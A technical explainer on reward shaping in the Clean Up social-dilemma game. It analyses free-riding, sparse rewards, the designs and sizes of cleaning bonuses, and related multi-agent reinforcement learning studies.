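# Reward shaping in sparse-reward social dilemmas: paying agents for pro-social subgoals without making those subgoals their goal

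## The Clean Up game and the two reasons learners fail at it

Reward shaping means giving a learning program extra rewards, beyond the one its designer cares about, so that it learns a useful intermediate step sooner. It is a technique in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program acts, receives a number as its reward, and gradually shifts towards the actions that led to higher numbers. Designers mostly use shaping when the reward they care about comes too rarely to learn from. Shaping is harder to use when several learners share a world and the intermediate step is work that none of them is rewarded for doing. A learner that skips the work may lack the skill, or it may do better by leaving the work to others, and the two cases look much the same from outside.

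The standard test case is Clean Up, a small video game in which apples grow only while somebody keeps a river clean. *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018) sets out its rules and shows that ordinary learning agents fail at it. *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game* (Hughes, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) lists a dozen studies that use it.

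### Policies, returns and sparse rewards

An agent is one learner in the game. At every time step it receives an observation, chooses an action and collects a reward, which is usually zero. Its policy is the rule that turns observations into actions. In most Clean Up experiments the policy sits in a neural network, whose output is a probability for each possible action. The return is the sum of the rewards over an episode, one complete run of the game. Learning algorithms normally discount it, so that a reward $t$ steps away counts for only $\gamma^t$ of its face value, and training pushes the policy towards a higher value of

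$$V = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r_t\right].$$

Hughes and colleagues (2025) set $\gamma = 0.99$, so an apple 100 steps away is worth about 0.37 of an apple now, and one 300 steps away is worth about 0.05.

In a shared world, each agent has its own rewards and return, and the other agents are part of its environment. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) judges a group by its per-capita return, the mean of the individual returns. It also notes that the agents are not told the rules, so an agent can learn what cleaning does only by trying it.

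A reward is sparse when untrained behaviour almost never triggers it. The update rule makes the trouble visible. The 2018 agents learned by A3C, an algorithm that keeps a running estimate $V(s)$ of the return to expect from each situation $s$ and compares what then happened with that estimate:

$$A_t = \sum_{i=0}^{k-1} \gamma^i r_{t+i} + \gamma^k V(s_{t+k}) - V(s_t).$$

The algorithm makes the action at time $t$ more likely if $A_t$ is positive and less likely if it is negative. If the agent never receives a reward, the estimates settle at zero and every term on the right is zero. The rewards then give the update no direction, so the agent can train for a very long time without improving.

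### The rules

An agent gets a reward of +1 for each apple it eats and no reward for anything else. Apples grow in an orchard, and they grow more slowly as waste builds up in a river in another part of the map. In Hughes and colleagues' 2018 version, new waste appears with probability 0.5 on every step until it covers 40% of the river, at which point apples stop growing. Episodes usually last 1000 steps.

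The parameters that Hughes and colleagues (2025) used for their artificial agents make the relation easy to work out. If $F$ is the polluted fraction of the river, the probability that an apple regrows is

$$p = 0.03 \times \frac{0.32 - F}{0.32}$$

for $F$ below 0.32, and zero from there on. A spotless river gives 0.03 and a river at 16% gives half that. (The 2018 appendix gives the probability as 0.125 times the river's "saturation", which fits the rest of that paper only if the number rises as the river gets cleaner.)

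An agent cleans by firing a beam that removes a little pollution a short distance in front of it, so it has to leave the orchard first and cannot clean and eat at the same time. Agents see only a small window around themselves, 15 by 15 cells in the 2018 game. Cleaning itself earns no reward. *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* (2023) states this as the default before adding a bonus of 0.01 for cleaning, and *The Importance of Credo in Multiagent Learning* (2022) describes cleaning as an unrewarded action that must happen before any agent earns anything. Agents in the 2018 game also have a fining beam, which takes 1 from the reward of the agent that fires it and 50 from the agent it hits. This beam has little to do with the river but explains some odd early scores.

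Scores from different published versions of Clean Up are not directly comparable because the versions differ in their maps, player numbers and rules. *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning* (McKee, Gemp and colleagues, 2020) and *Should I tear down this wall?* (2020) both use five players on a map of 25 by 18 cells. The 2025 study also uses five players, but its map is 23 by 16. *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022) has seven players, and its beam removes the target from play for 50 steps instead of fining it. *SocialJax* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2025), a much faster reimplementation with its own layouts, keeps the seven players.

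Two further differences change the problem itself. In *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2026), every shot of the cleaning beam subtracts 1 from the agent's reward, so cleaning directly lowers its reward as well as taking time away from eating. In the 2018 version, each training episode starts with the river's waste just above the level at which apples stop growing, whereas Guo and colleagues describe their river as unpolluted for the first 50 steps.

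### What makes it a social dilemma

In a social dilemma, each agent gains by not contributing, but all are better off if enough of them contribute. A free-rider in Clean Up eats the apples that other agents' cleaning makes possible but does no cleaning itself. *Learning Reciprocity in Complex Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2019) notes that if every agent free-rides, no apples appear and no agent earns any reward.

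Hughes and colleagues (2018) turn the idea into inequalities. Sort the possible policies into two sets with no overlap, cooperating policies (here, those that clean) and defecting ones (those that only eat). Take a game with $N$ agents. Let $R_c(k)$ be the average return of an agent that cooperates while $k$ of the other $N-1$ agents cooperate, and $R_d(k)$ the average return of an agent that defects in the same company. The game is a sequential social dilemma if three conditions hold:

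1. $R_c(N-1) > R_d(0)$. Everybody cleaning beats nobody cleaning.
2. $R_c(N-1) > R_c(0)$. Cleaning along with everybody else beats being the only one who cleans.
3. $R_d(k) > R_c(k)$ for small $k$, for large $k$, or for both. With small $k$ the name for this is fear: an agent does better to defect when few others cooperate. With large $k$ it is greed: an agent does better to defect when most others cooperate.

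(The published definition counts cooperators a little differently; counting only the *other* cooperators matches the paper's diagrams.) The dilemma is "sequential" because cooperating takes a long run of small actions, rather than the single choice of a textbook game. It is also intertemporal, meaning that over a short enough horizon the best policy is always to defect. For example, an agent standing among ripe apples does best over the next ten steps by eating.

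A Schelling diagram, named after the economist Thomas Schelling, plots $R_c(k)$ and $R_d(k)$ against $k$. The gap between the curves at each $k$ is what one agent would gain or lose by switching between cleaning and free-riding, so the diagram shows the Nash equilibria, which are sets of policies where no agent gains by changing only its own. A group with $m$ cleaners is in equilibrium if no cleaner would gain by stopping, $R_c(m-1) \ge R_d(m-1)$, and no free-rider would gain by starting, $R_d(m) \ge R_c(m)$. This test covers only switches between those two types of policy, so an agent might still do better with a policy the diagram leaves out.

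### Drawing the diagram for Clean Up

The payoffs of a textbook game can be copied from a table, but nobody can write Clean Up's cooperating policy by hand, so Hughes and colleagues (2018) trained one. They removed some agents' ability to clean, so those agents could only free-ride, and gave the others a small group reward to encourage cooperation. They then plotted the average returns for groups with different mixtures of the two. Hughes and colleagues (2025), retelling the experiment, report that Clean Up met the first two conditions and met the third through greed, meaning that when the four others cleaned, a free-rider earned more than a fifth cleaner did.

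The curves compare two particular kinds of trained agent. The cleaners had whatever skill the group reward produced, and the free-riders could not clean even where cleaning would have increased their reward. The curves are enough to show that the temptation to free-ride exists, but their exact height depends on how the agents were made. The researchers also added a reward before they measured anything. If the agents had been rewarded only for apples, there might have been no cleaners to plot.

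The 2025 study reports figures for 120 human participants in groups of five, each of which played 14 episodes. Afterwards, the researchers classified a player as a cooperator in any episode where they spent at least 76 steps cleaning, and as a defector otherwise. The average number of apples eaten was as follows.

| | No other player cooperates | All four others cooperate |
|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates | 150.0 | 372.2 |
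| Player defects | 109.6 | 465.5 |

Defecting was worth about 93 extra apples with four cooperators around, but cooperating was worth about 40 extra with none around, so there was greed but no fear. On these numbers, neither "everyone cleans" nor "no one cleans" is an equilibrium. The curves must cross somewhere in between, and a group would tend to settle with some members cleaning and the others relying on them. The left-hand column should be read with care, though, because the "defectors" were people who cleaned for fewer than 76 steps, not necessarily people who never cleaned. The human version was also forgiving, since the river started clean and apples kept growing until pollution reached 60%. No one assigned players to clean or not, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

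SocialJax reports a different result when few agents cooperate. Guo and colleagues drew their diagram using agents trained on a shared reward as cooperators and agents trained on individual reward as defectors, and averaged over 30 episodes. They also found greed, but in their version apples don't grow until at least three agents cooperate. An agent that starts cleaning while the other six free-ride still gets no apples, so it has no reason to switch in either direction, and universal free-riding is a weak equilibrium. This difference matters a lot for training cleaners, because even an agent that has fully mastered cleaning gets no benefit from it until two others have done the same.

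### The learning obstacle

In the 2018 setup, a novice starts each episode with a saturated river and an empty orchard. It earns nothing by wandering, standing still or firing the cleaning beam at a wall. For apples to grow, it has to walk to the river, face the waste and fire at it repeatedly, clearing it faster than new waste arrives, which is every second step on average. Then it or another agent has to be in the orchard when an apple appears.

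A little cleaning hardly helps. Under the 2025 parameters, reducing river pollution from 32% to 31% raises the apple regrowth probability from zero to just under 0.001. Any resulting apple appears much later, so discounting reduces its value, and it grows away from the cleaner. If another agent eats it, the reward reinforces whatever that agent was doing, which was probably waiting in the orchard.

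The learning obstacle is that the main reward, apples eaten, depends on things the novice cannot yet do: reaching the river, aiming, and removing pollution at the right time. Hughes and colleagues (2025) stress how much of this is skill. They write that one individual working alone would need a long time to clean the river, and could manage it only by being good at moving around and aiming. Greed plays no part in this difficulty, because an agent alone on the map, with every apple to itself, would face the same empty orchard and get no reward.

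### The incentive obstacle

Even an agent that cleans well earns more by staying in the orchard while others keep the river clean. Further practice does not change this and, if anything, better learning takes the agent to the orchard sooner. This is the incentive obstacle, and the greed inequality, $R_d(k) > R_c(k)$ for large $k$, is its exact statement.

The human experiment comes close to isolating the incentive problem because the participants already knew how to play. They had completed six tutorials on the controls, the river and the apples, and their groups' scores did not change significantly between the first and last episodes of either condition, so there is little sign that they were still learning. They still had an incentive to leave the cleaning to others. Within a group, each extra step a player spent cleaning, relative to the group's average, was associated with about one fewer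 apple for that player (a regression slope of −0.97). Between groups, each extra step of average cleaning was associated with 3.69 more apples per player.

The same people also played under two conditions. In one, every player had a distinct colour and a visible record of recent cleaning. In the other, players all looked alike to one another and saw only their own record. Groups cleaned for 396 steps on average when players were identifiable and 337 when they were anonymous, and their scores fell from 1227 to 982. Hughes and colleagues (2025) describe anonymity as destroying cooperation, which is strong language for a drop of about 15% in cleaning and 20% in score. But the direction is clear, and skill cannot explain the drop because the same people played in both conditions.

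A designer needs to distinguish the two obstacles because a remedy for one can leave the other in place. Rewarding novices for cleaning can teach them how, but once the reward ends, a skilled player still gains 93 apples by stopping. Changing who benefits from the apples can remove the temptation to stop, but a novice facing a saturated river may still never discover the cleaning beam.

### How unmodified learners score

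Hughes and colleagues (2018) report that in the original experiments the A3C baseline, trained on apples and fines alone, "fails to find socially beneficial outcomes". They plot its returns over training but don't give numbers. McKee and colleagues do give numbers for a closely related algorithm. They trained four populations of 30 selfish agents, drawing five at a time to play, and measured a mean collective return of −9.9 (standard deviation 11.7). The best populations in the same study, whose rewards favoured high earnings for the other players, reached 1938.5.

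Early in training, returns were well below zero because untrained agents constantly fired the fining beam. The agents soon learned to stop fining one another, so the algorithm was working, but they never learned to clean. An agent's reward drops by 1 as soon as its beam hits someone, which gives the update rule an immediate signal, while cleaning produces none. *Should I tear down this wall?* likewise reports that standard algorithms find no effective policy for the game, and gets around the problem by rewarding some of its agents for the waste they remove.

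The current baseline does no better. Guo and colleagues trained seven agents for 300 million time steps with independent PPO, a widely used algorithm in which each agent learns from its own experience. They also varied how much of its reward each agent shared with the others. The sharing ratio below is what an agent gains when another agent receives a reward, divided by what it gains when it receives the same reward itself.

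| Sharing ratio | Mean return in Clean Up |
|---|---|
| 0 (individual reward) | 0 ± 0 |
| 0.25 | 1260 ± 87 |
| 0.5 | 1780 ± 340 |
| 0.75 | 1310 ± 410 |
| 1 (common reward) | 970 ± 90 |

With individual rewards, the agents earned nothing and evidently collected almost no apples even during the 50 unpolluted steps at the start. They scored 9.28 on the suite's cleaning measure, which counts cleaned river tiles, while agents with a common reward scored 109.54.

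With a common reward, the same algorithm in the same game learned to clean without any bonus for cleaning. Sharing the reward eases both obstacles at once. It removes the incentive to free-ride deliberately, because no agent loses anything when another eats the apple. It also makes learning easier, because an agent at the river now receives a reward whenever anybody in the orchard eats, where before it received nothing. The comparison therefore doesn't show how much each obstacle contributed to the failure.

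Two other results from the suite suggest that the learning obstacle exists apart from any conflict of interest. The common reward did worse than sharing by half, 970 against 1780. Guo and colleagues attribute this to credit assignment, because an agent has trouble telling which of its own actions earned rewards when all rewards are pooled. They also tested value decomposition networks, which train all the agents to maximise a single team value, so the agents have no conflict of interest. Those agents scored 13.71 on the cleaning measure, hardly more than the selfish ones.

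## Choosing which behaviour to pay for, and whom to pay

A bonus for cleaning gives an agent early in training something to learn from before the first apple grows. The designer has to choose whether to give the bonus for firing the beam, removing a unit of pollution, having a clean river, or cleaning as much as the other players. These options differ in how soon an agent first earns the bonus by chance, and in how it can collect the bonus without helping anyone.

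### The beam, the waste and the river

An action bonus rewards an agent each time it fires the cleaning beam. In meltingpot-pz's *Clean Up*, a reimplementation of the seven-player game, firing that beam is one of nine actions, so an agent acting at random would collect the bonus about a hundred times in a 1000-step episode. It first learns to fire more often, wherever it is. The beam reaches only three cells, so a shot from the orchard usually hits grass. A free-rider can stay in the orchard, keep eating apples and still collect the whole bonus by firing there.

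An easy reward like this can keep agents from learning anything better. *Melting Pot 2.0* includes a chemistry game in which players can run complicated reaction cycles for large rewards or hold a "distractor" molecule for a small, steady one. Holding the molecule is a shallow local optimum, meaning that it earns more than similar policies but much less than some very different ones, and agents that have learned it often find it hard to explore anything else. The problem is less severe when there are fewer distractors than players, because someone always has to go without. Shots into the grass have no such limit, so every agent can keep firing them.

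An outcome bonus rewards an agent for each unit of pollution that its own beam removes. This reward is harder to find by chance, since the agent has to be at the river and facing the waste, but a saturated river offers plenty of targets. The novice then learns the important parts of cleaning: going to the river, aiming and firing. A free-rider in the orchard earns no bonus. The total bonus is also limited by how quickly waste appears. If new waste appears with probability 0.5 per step, the group can remove about 500 new units in 1000 steps, however many agents compete for them.

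The weakness is that removing a unit of waste earns the same bonus whether or not it helps the apples. Under the parameters that Hughes and colleagues (2025) used for their agents, new waste arrives just as fast in a river at 31% pollution as in a clean one. An agent could hold pollution at 31% by removing each new unit, and earn the same steady bonus as an agent that keeps the river clean, while apples regrow at one thirty-second of the rate. Waste is also easier to find in a dirty river, so an agent that cared mostly about the bonus might prefer the river dirty.

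A state bonus pays for the river being clean, for example an amount on every step that rises as the polluted fraction falls. All agents collect it equally, so a free-rider in the orchard earns exactly as much as the agent doing the work. It does arrive sooner than apples, and nobody has to be in the orchard to pick it up. But if one agent clears some waste while another walks in circles, the bonus reinforces both behaviours. In SocialJax, where the river starts unpolluted, agents would also collect it at first for doing nothing. (Paying for *changes* in the river's state works differently, because the agent then loses when waste returns.)

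Designers can combine these. marl-factory-grid (2023), a software package with its own cleaning task, sets a reward of 0.5 for a cleaning action that works, −0.1 for one that fails and 4.5 for when everything is clean. If a fraction $p$ of attempts succeed, the average pay per attempt, leaving out the final reward, is

$$0.5p - 0.1(1-p),$$

which is positive only if $p$ is above 1/6. The charge for failure makes blind firing unprofitable for an agent that rarely hits dirt. Unfortunately, that also describes a novice. An agent that misses more than five times in six may learn to stop trying, much as agents in Clean Up soon learn not to use the fining beam.

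### Paying agents for keeping up with the group

A relative bonus depends on how much an agent cleans compared with the others. Hughes and colleagues (2025) used one to model people's concern for their reputation. Their agents maximise

$$r = r_e + r_i,$$

where $r_e$ is the reward from the game, mostly apples, and $r_i$ is an intrinsic reward, a term that the agent computes for itself:

$$r_i = \begin{cases} -\alpha\,(\bar{c} - c_{\text{self}}) & \text{if the agent is below the average,} \\ -\beta\,(c_{\text{self}} - \bar{c}) & \text{if it is at or above the average.} \end{cases}$$

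Here $c_{\text{self}}$ is the agent's own contribution level and $\bar{c}$ is the group's average. Each agent's $\alpha$ is drawn from between 2.4 and 3.0, and its $\beta$ from between 0.16 and 0.20. The researchers note that intrinsic rewards are mathematically equivalent to shaping, so this reward counts as a bonus even though it is never positive.

The contribution level is a fading count of the steps on which the agent cleaned. On every step, the old level shrinks by 3%, and the agent adds 1 if it has just cleaned:

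$$c^t = 0.97\,c^{t-1} + q^t, \qquad q^t \in \{0, 1\}.$$

A single cleaning step loses half its weight in about 23 steps, and an agent that cleaned on every step would approach a level of 33.

Suppose that the group's average is 6, which corresponds to cleaning on about 18% of steps, and take the middle values $\alpha = 2.7$ and $\beta = 0.18$. An agent at 4 is below the average, and its intrinsic reward is

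$$r_i = -2.7 \times (6 - 4) = -5.4.$$

An agent at 8 is above it, and gets

$$r_i = -0.18 \times (8 - 6) = -0.36.$$

Across the full ranges of $\alpha$ and $\beta$, the loss per step is between 4.8 and 6.0 for the agent at 4, and between 0.32 and 0.40 for the agent at 8. At the middle values, the loss from being behind is 15 times the loss from being ahead by the same amount. An apple in this game is worth 1.

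The highest possible value of $r_i$ is zero, which an agent gets by matching the average exactly. If nobody cleans, everybody matches the average, so the whole group can get the maximum while the river stays filthy. The first agent to clean is even penalised. Its level rises from 0 to 1 and the average rises to 0.2, so it is 0.8 ahead and loses 0.144. The four others are now 0.2 behind, and each loses 0.54. If one of them also cleans, its loss drops to about 0.11. A novice therefore first learns to clean when others have been cleaning. Free-riders get no reward from this term, and they take the largest losses as long as somebody else is cleaning.

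A relative bonus needs more information than other bonuses. Each agent has to know what everyone has contributed, so the researchers put a record of recent contributions into its observations. One limitation they list is that all the agents must know from the start that cleaning is what counts.

To find out how much the record matters, they trained 120 agents with accurate information (the identifiable condition) and another 120 with very noisy information (the anonymous condition). Every agent had its own network and learned from 100 million steps of play, in groups of five drawn at random for each episode. They then switched learning off, divided each population into 24 groups and ran seven episodes with each group.

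| | Identifiable | Anonymous |
|---|---|---|
| Group score | 604 | 339 |
| Steps spent cleaning, per group | 422 | 299 |
| Turn-taking (0 to 1) | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| Territoriality (0 to 1) | 0.42 | 0.58 |

A turn-taking score of 0 means one agent took every turn at the river, and a score of 1 means all five rotated. A territoriality score of 1 means each agent kept to its own part of the river. With accurate information, the groups cleaned more and shared the work by rotation rather than by territory, as the human groups did. The agents' apple score rose by 78%, compared with 25% for the human groups. However, the researchers chose how much noise to add, so the size of the agents' increase partly depends on that choice. Test episodes in both conditions also started with a clean river and a full orchard, so some of the apples in both scores didn't depend on cleaning.

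### Whether the reputation term only nudges exploration

Hughes and colleagues (2025) argue that their term does not make agents value cleaning itself. The term is never positive, so agents can get positive reward only from apples, and they report that by the end of training it is much smaller than the apple reward. They conclude that it works by nudging the learning process, so that the population tries policies it would otherwise have missed and discovers cleaning. If they are right, the term does something close to what a designer wants from a bonus, because the agents learn to clean while apples remain their goal.

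The interpretation is newer than the experiment and is based on the same evidence. McKee, Hughes and colleagues (2021) reported the same formula and results in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of reputation and cooperation in human groups*, but explained them by agents being motivated to cultivate a good reputation.

The argument from the sign of the term is sound, because an agent that cleans while nobody else does loses a little through $r_i$, whereas a preference for cleaning would make it gain.

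The argument from the size of $r_i$ is weaker, because agents seldom incur a penalty that works. If four agents hold their contribution levels at 3 and the fifth stops cleaning, the fifth's level sinks towards 0, the average settles at 2.4, and that agent loses about 6.5 on every step. In the identifiable groups, an agent's share of the group score came to about 0.12 per step, so the time saved by not cleaning could not make up for this loss. An agent that keeps pace with the others loses nothing, so $r_i$ would also be small at the end of training if the term were still keeping every agent at work.

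It is also hard to see how the term could have been small, because agents that take turns are bound to earn reward at different times. Even if the five took single cleaning steps in perfect rotation, 422 per episode, the published formulas would give total losses of roughly 1,700, nearly three times the group's score of 604. Longer turns would widen the gaps between agents. If the losses really were small, something outside the formulas must have reduced them. Perhaps the code scales the contributions, or agents compare themselves only with players in view, as one passage in the supplement suggests. The supplement supports the claim with a statistical test showing that agents received less intrinsic than extrinsic reward. If the test used signed totals, a large negative number would have passed as easily as a small one.

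Comparing identifiable and anonymous groups doesn't show whether the term helps exploration or enforces cleaning, since both groups trained with it. Anonymous groups would clean less either way, because noise in the record should make cleaning harder to discover if the term helps exploration, and free-riding harder to deter if it enforces cleaning. A direct test would set $r_i$ to zero for the trained identifiable agents and let them keep learning from apples alone. On the nudging account, they should keep cleaning. But the 2018 experiment found greed among learning agents too, which is a reason to expect that some of them would return to the orchard.

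### Paying every agent or only some

*Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* gave every agent a small bonus for cleaning, because training took far longer without it. The paper aimed to study social behaviour once it had emerged, so how the agents had come to clean mattered less. Rewarding every agent also gives each one a chance to learn the skill, and no agent has to depend on a particular partner.

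Clean Up rarely needs everyone at the river. According to *Melting Pot 2.0*, apples in the seven-player version grow at the best rate when two players clean at once. If a bonus draws all seven to the river, ripe apples go uneaten, and meltingpot-pz lists this over-cleaning as a failure, along with nobody cleaning. The right number of cleaners depends on the version. In SocialJax, apples don't grow until three agents cooperate, so paying only one or two agents could leave the whole group without apples.

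*Should I tear down this wall?* trained a "prosocial" policy with +1 for each unit of waste removed and an "antisocial" one with −1. In a group that includes the prosocial policy, at least one agent cleans the river from early on, so apples appear and the rest can learn to harvest them. But the others then have little reason to learn to clean, and an agent with the penalty has a reason not to. The designer has in effect assigned the roles of cleaner and free-rider in advance. That was acceptable here because the study had a different purpose and needed only agents that could get the game going.

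Fixed roles become a problem when the group's membership changes. Melting Pot, by Leibo and colleagues, includes a test for this called universalization, which fills every place in the game with copies of a single policy. In Clean Up, a policy that only eats scores low because nobody cleans, and one that cleans too much scores low because hardly anybody eats. A group of paid cleaners and unpaid eaters would probably fail this test whichever policy was copied.

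A designer could also give the bonus to only a few agents, chosen afresh for each episode. If the agents cannot tell who will receive it, this changes little, because giving two agents out of seven a bonus of $b$ is on average the same as giving all seven $2b/7$. An agent that can see whether the bonus applies to it could learn to clean when it does and eat when it doesn't. Its cleaning would then depend on a signal unrelated to the state of the river.

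### How Melting Pot trained its background players

Melting Pot tests how well agents cope with strangers after training, so it supplies strangers with known habits, called background players. In Clean Up, these include altruists that mostly clean and rarely eat, free-riders that never clean, players that switch between cleaning and eating every 250 steps, and reciprocators that clean only while others do.

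Leibo and colleagues used extra rewards to train background players. The game's program emits an event when something happens, such as a player eating an apple, and they attached rewards to whichever events would produce the behaviour they wanted. In Capture the Flag, for example, the rewards were 1 for zapping an opponent, 2 for zapping the opponent carrying the flag, 3 for returning a dropped flag, 5 for picking up the other team's flag and 25 for capturing it. These players learned from the events directly, whereas the agents under test learned from pixels and the game's ordinary reward.

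Some habits are too complicated for a single reward function. For these, the researchers trained one network on several goals, each tied to an event. The active goal changed at random intervals, and the network earned reward for following it. A short hand-written program then chose among the learned behaviours with rules of the form "if this event happens, run that behaviour". This produced, for example, a Clean Up player that cleans only if other players are cleaning. The researchers also ran candidate players for 10 to 30 episodes and rejected any that had not learned to pursue their target event.

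This method rewards cleaning and eating separately, so the two rewards never have to compete within a single sum. The drawback is that someone has to write the rule for when to clean, because the agent doesn't learn it. That is feasible for a test partner with one simple habit, but much harder for an agent that should respond sensibly to any group.

The background players are also unusual because their designers wanted some of them to pursue the subgoal. A player meant to act as an altruist can ignore ripe apples and still do its job. The agents under test trained without a cleaning reward, and in Clean Up only those that shared the group's reward learned policies significantly better than random.

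### Overcooked and partners with different bonuses

In the cooking game Overcooked, players fetch ingredients, put them in a pot, collect a dish, fill it with soup and deliver it. The team shares the main reward, which comes from deliveries, so no cook gains by leaving the work to a partner. This removes the incentive obstacle, but the learning obstacle remains because that reward is sparse. Players have to get a long chain of steps right before anyone receives it.

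Most researchers therefore reward intermediate steps. *Melting Pot 2.0* supports the usual scheme but leaves it off by default, and tells users who turn it on for training to set the step rewards back to zero at test time. Its baselines trained without these rewards and scored very low, which the paper attributes to how hard it is for several cooks to discover the recipe together.

*Zero Shot Coordination for Sparse Reward Tasks with Diverse Reward Shapings* (Powell, Yu and Tokekar, 2026) uses six step rewards, each with a weight from 0 to 10. Three reward the actions of placing an ingredient in a pot, picking up a dish and picking up soup. The other three reward being near the dish dispenser, a pot or the soup. A cook can collect these last three by standing in the right place, so they resemble the state bonus in Clean Up, except that each cook earns its own.

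They trained a small neural network on 41 earlier runs to predict the main reward that a set of weights would produce, then used it to choose the best of 1000 random sets. The chosen weights averaged between 9.5 and 9.7 for the three completed steps but only 1.3 for being near a pot. This suggests that it is better to reward cooks for completing steps than for being in a particular place, although 41 runs is not many and the weight for being near the soup was still fairly high, at 6.7.

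The study's main question was how to prepare an agent for partners trained with the same main reward but different step rewards. The partners' reward weights were chosen at random and unknown to the agent. As a baseline, the researchers used an existing method that trains one agent to work with a varied population, all under one set of weights. They then trained ten such agents, each under a different set of weights, and had them choose each action by majority vote. To separate the effect of varying the weights from that of voting, they also tested a vote among ten agents trained under the same weights. The table gives the main reward on three kitchen layouts, excluding step rewards.

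| | Random3 | Random0_Medium | Unident_S |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent, one set of weights | 20.6 | 15.0 | 22.5 |
| Ten agents, same weights | 67.4 | 36.2 | 35.8 |
| Ten agents, random weights | 85.6 | 49.3 | 54.2 |
| Ten agents, weights spread evenly over the range | 131.4 | 58.7 | 69.7 |
| Ten agents, weights chosen by the predicting network | 123.2 | 59.3 | 78.5 |

Voting accounts for a good part of the improvement, since ten agents trained under the same weights already did much better than one. Varying the weights helped further on every layout. Scores were 62% to 119% higher than with identical weights, whether the weights were spread evenly or chosen by the network.

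In these final tests, Powell and colleagues did not pair the agents with unfamiliar partners trained under the *same* step rewards, so it isn't clear how much of the difficulty comes from the partner's different bonuses and how much from the partner being a stranger. Varied weights might also help just by making the ten voters less alike. Still, it would be unwise to assume that two agents will work well together because their main reward is the same.

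In Clean Up the mismatch could do more damage, because the partners' bonuses also affect who goes to the river. An agent that trained with partners who received large bonuses for cleaning may never have had to clean, and it would earn little reward in a group where nobody else had learned to.

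## Setting the size of the bonus

Agents given a bonus of 0.01 for cleaning can learn to behave very differently from agents given a bonus of 1 for the same act. If the bonus is too small, it may have no visible effect on training. If it is too large, agents earn more from cleaning the river than from eating apples, and ripe apples go uneaten. The bonuses in two published Clean Up experiments differed by a factor of 100.

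### A bonus of 0.01 and a bonus of 1

In *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior*, a dissertation by Niko Grupen, agents received a reward of 1 for eating an apple and 0.01 for cleaning pollution. Grupen used the same ratio in Capture the Flag, where capturing the flag earned 1 and each useful step towards it, such as picking the flag up, earned 0.01. The bonuses were proportionally larger in the cooking game, where agents received 20 for delivering a soup, 1 for each tomato put in the pot and 1 for pouring the soup into a dish. A soup takes three tomatoes, so the bonuses for making one add up to 4, a fifth of the delivery reward.

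Grupen tested what the trained agents relied on by using concept bottleneck policies, a method presented in *Concept-Based Understanding of Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* (Grupen, Jaques and colleagues, 2022). The network first estimates quantities a person can understand, such as the position of the nearest pollution, and then chooses an action from those estimates alone. A researcher can overwrite one estimate and see what changes.

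In Clean Up, the analysis revealed that Agent 1 was free-riding on Agent 4. Agent 4 ran to and from the river to clean it, apples grew in the part of the orchard it had left, and Agent 1 went there to eat them. Agent 1 timed its run using its estimates of the nearest pollution and the direction Agent 4 was facing. Overwriting either estimate severely disrupted Agent 1's behaviour and made it collide with Agent 2. All the agents could earn the same 0.01 bonus for cleaning, so free-riding can persist under a bonus of this size. The analysis doesn't show how often it does, or whether a larger bonus would have changed how the agents shared the work.

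The training runs lasted 25 million steps. Grupen tried several batch sizes, learning rates and other settings, but the published list gives only one value for the bonus. He did try nine weights for the concept loss, a training penalty for estimating the concepts wrongly. At weights up to 0.5, the agents scored about as well as ordinary PPO agents. Above 0.75 their scores fell, and from 5 upwards they fell to zero everywhere except in the easiest kitchen, because the penalty outweighed the reward. The concept loss isn't a reward, so these numbers don't carry over to a cleaning bonus, but a similar series of runs would show how large a bonus can get before agents start to neglect the apples.

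In *Should I tear down this wall?*, the "prosocial" policy received +1 for each unit of waste, the same as for an apple, and the "antisocial" policy received −1. The researchers trained the two together in groups of five, with one to four prosocial players. They report that the trained groups behaved sensibly and collected nearly as many apples as possible. The average group scored 1570 over 1000 steps, or about 0.31 per player per step.

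The scores also suggest that the prosocial players ate a fair number of apples as well as cleaning, assuming the published scores leave out the bonus. The Gini index, which measures inequality from 0 (everyone scores the same) to nearly 1 (one player takes everything), averaged 0.1966. If the prosocial players had eaten nothing and the others had shared the apples equally, the index would equal the prosocial share of the group. That share ranges from 0.2 with one prosocial player to 0.8 with four, and its average over the four mixtures is 0.5, much higher than the actual figure.

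This experiment didn't try a second value either, so how behaviour changes between 0.01 and 1 remains open.

### A worst-case rule

A designer can get some protection from counting alone. Suppose that an episode allows at most $K$ bonuses of size $b$. Take two outcomes, A and B, with main rewards $U_A$ and $U_B$, and suppose that A is better by at least $\Delta$. If the agent collected $n_A$ bonuses in A and $n_B$ in B, the difference in total reward is

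$$(U_A - U_B) + b\,(n_A - n_B) \;\ge\; \Delta - bK.$$

The right-hand side covers the worst case, in which the worse outcome earned all $K$ bonuses and the better one earned none. If $bK$ is less than $\Delta$, the bonuses cannot make the worse outcome score higher than the better one.

In a 1000-step episode of Clean Up with at most one bonus per step, $K = 1000$. Apples come in whole numbers, so the smallest difference that matters is $\Delta = 1$, and the rule requires $b < 0.001$. Grupen's bonus of 0.01 is ten times too large for this guarantee. An agent that cleaned on every step would collect 10 in bonuses and earn more total reward than an agent that ate nine more apples and never cleaned.

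The river would probably run out of waste before that happened, since only about 500 new units arrive per episode in the 2018 version. If we also count the waste there at the start, the limit on $b$ is a little under 0.002, so 0.01 still exceeds it.

A bonus that breaks the rule can still do only limited damage. Let P be the agent's best policy when only apples count, and Q its best policy when the bonus counts as well. Q must do at least as well as P on the combined reward, so

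$$U_P - U_Q \;\le\; b\,(n_Q - n_P) \;\le\; bK.$$

At $b = 0.01$, the bonus can therefore make an agent lose at most 10 apples per episode, about 3% of the average player's score of 314 in *Should I tear down this wall?*. At $b = 1$, the same formula allows a loss of 1000 apples, which is more than that average score, so the limit offers no protection. Both results assume that the other agents' behaviour stays fixed.

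The rule compares the outcomes of single episodes, whereas a learning algorithm compares averages. Suppose an agent eats 300 apples on average under one policy and 299.5 under another. The gap is smaller than one apple, so even a bonus just under 0.001 could give the second policy the higher average reward if the agent cleaned much more under it. The rule guarantees only that an agent won't give up a whole apple on average.

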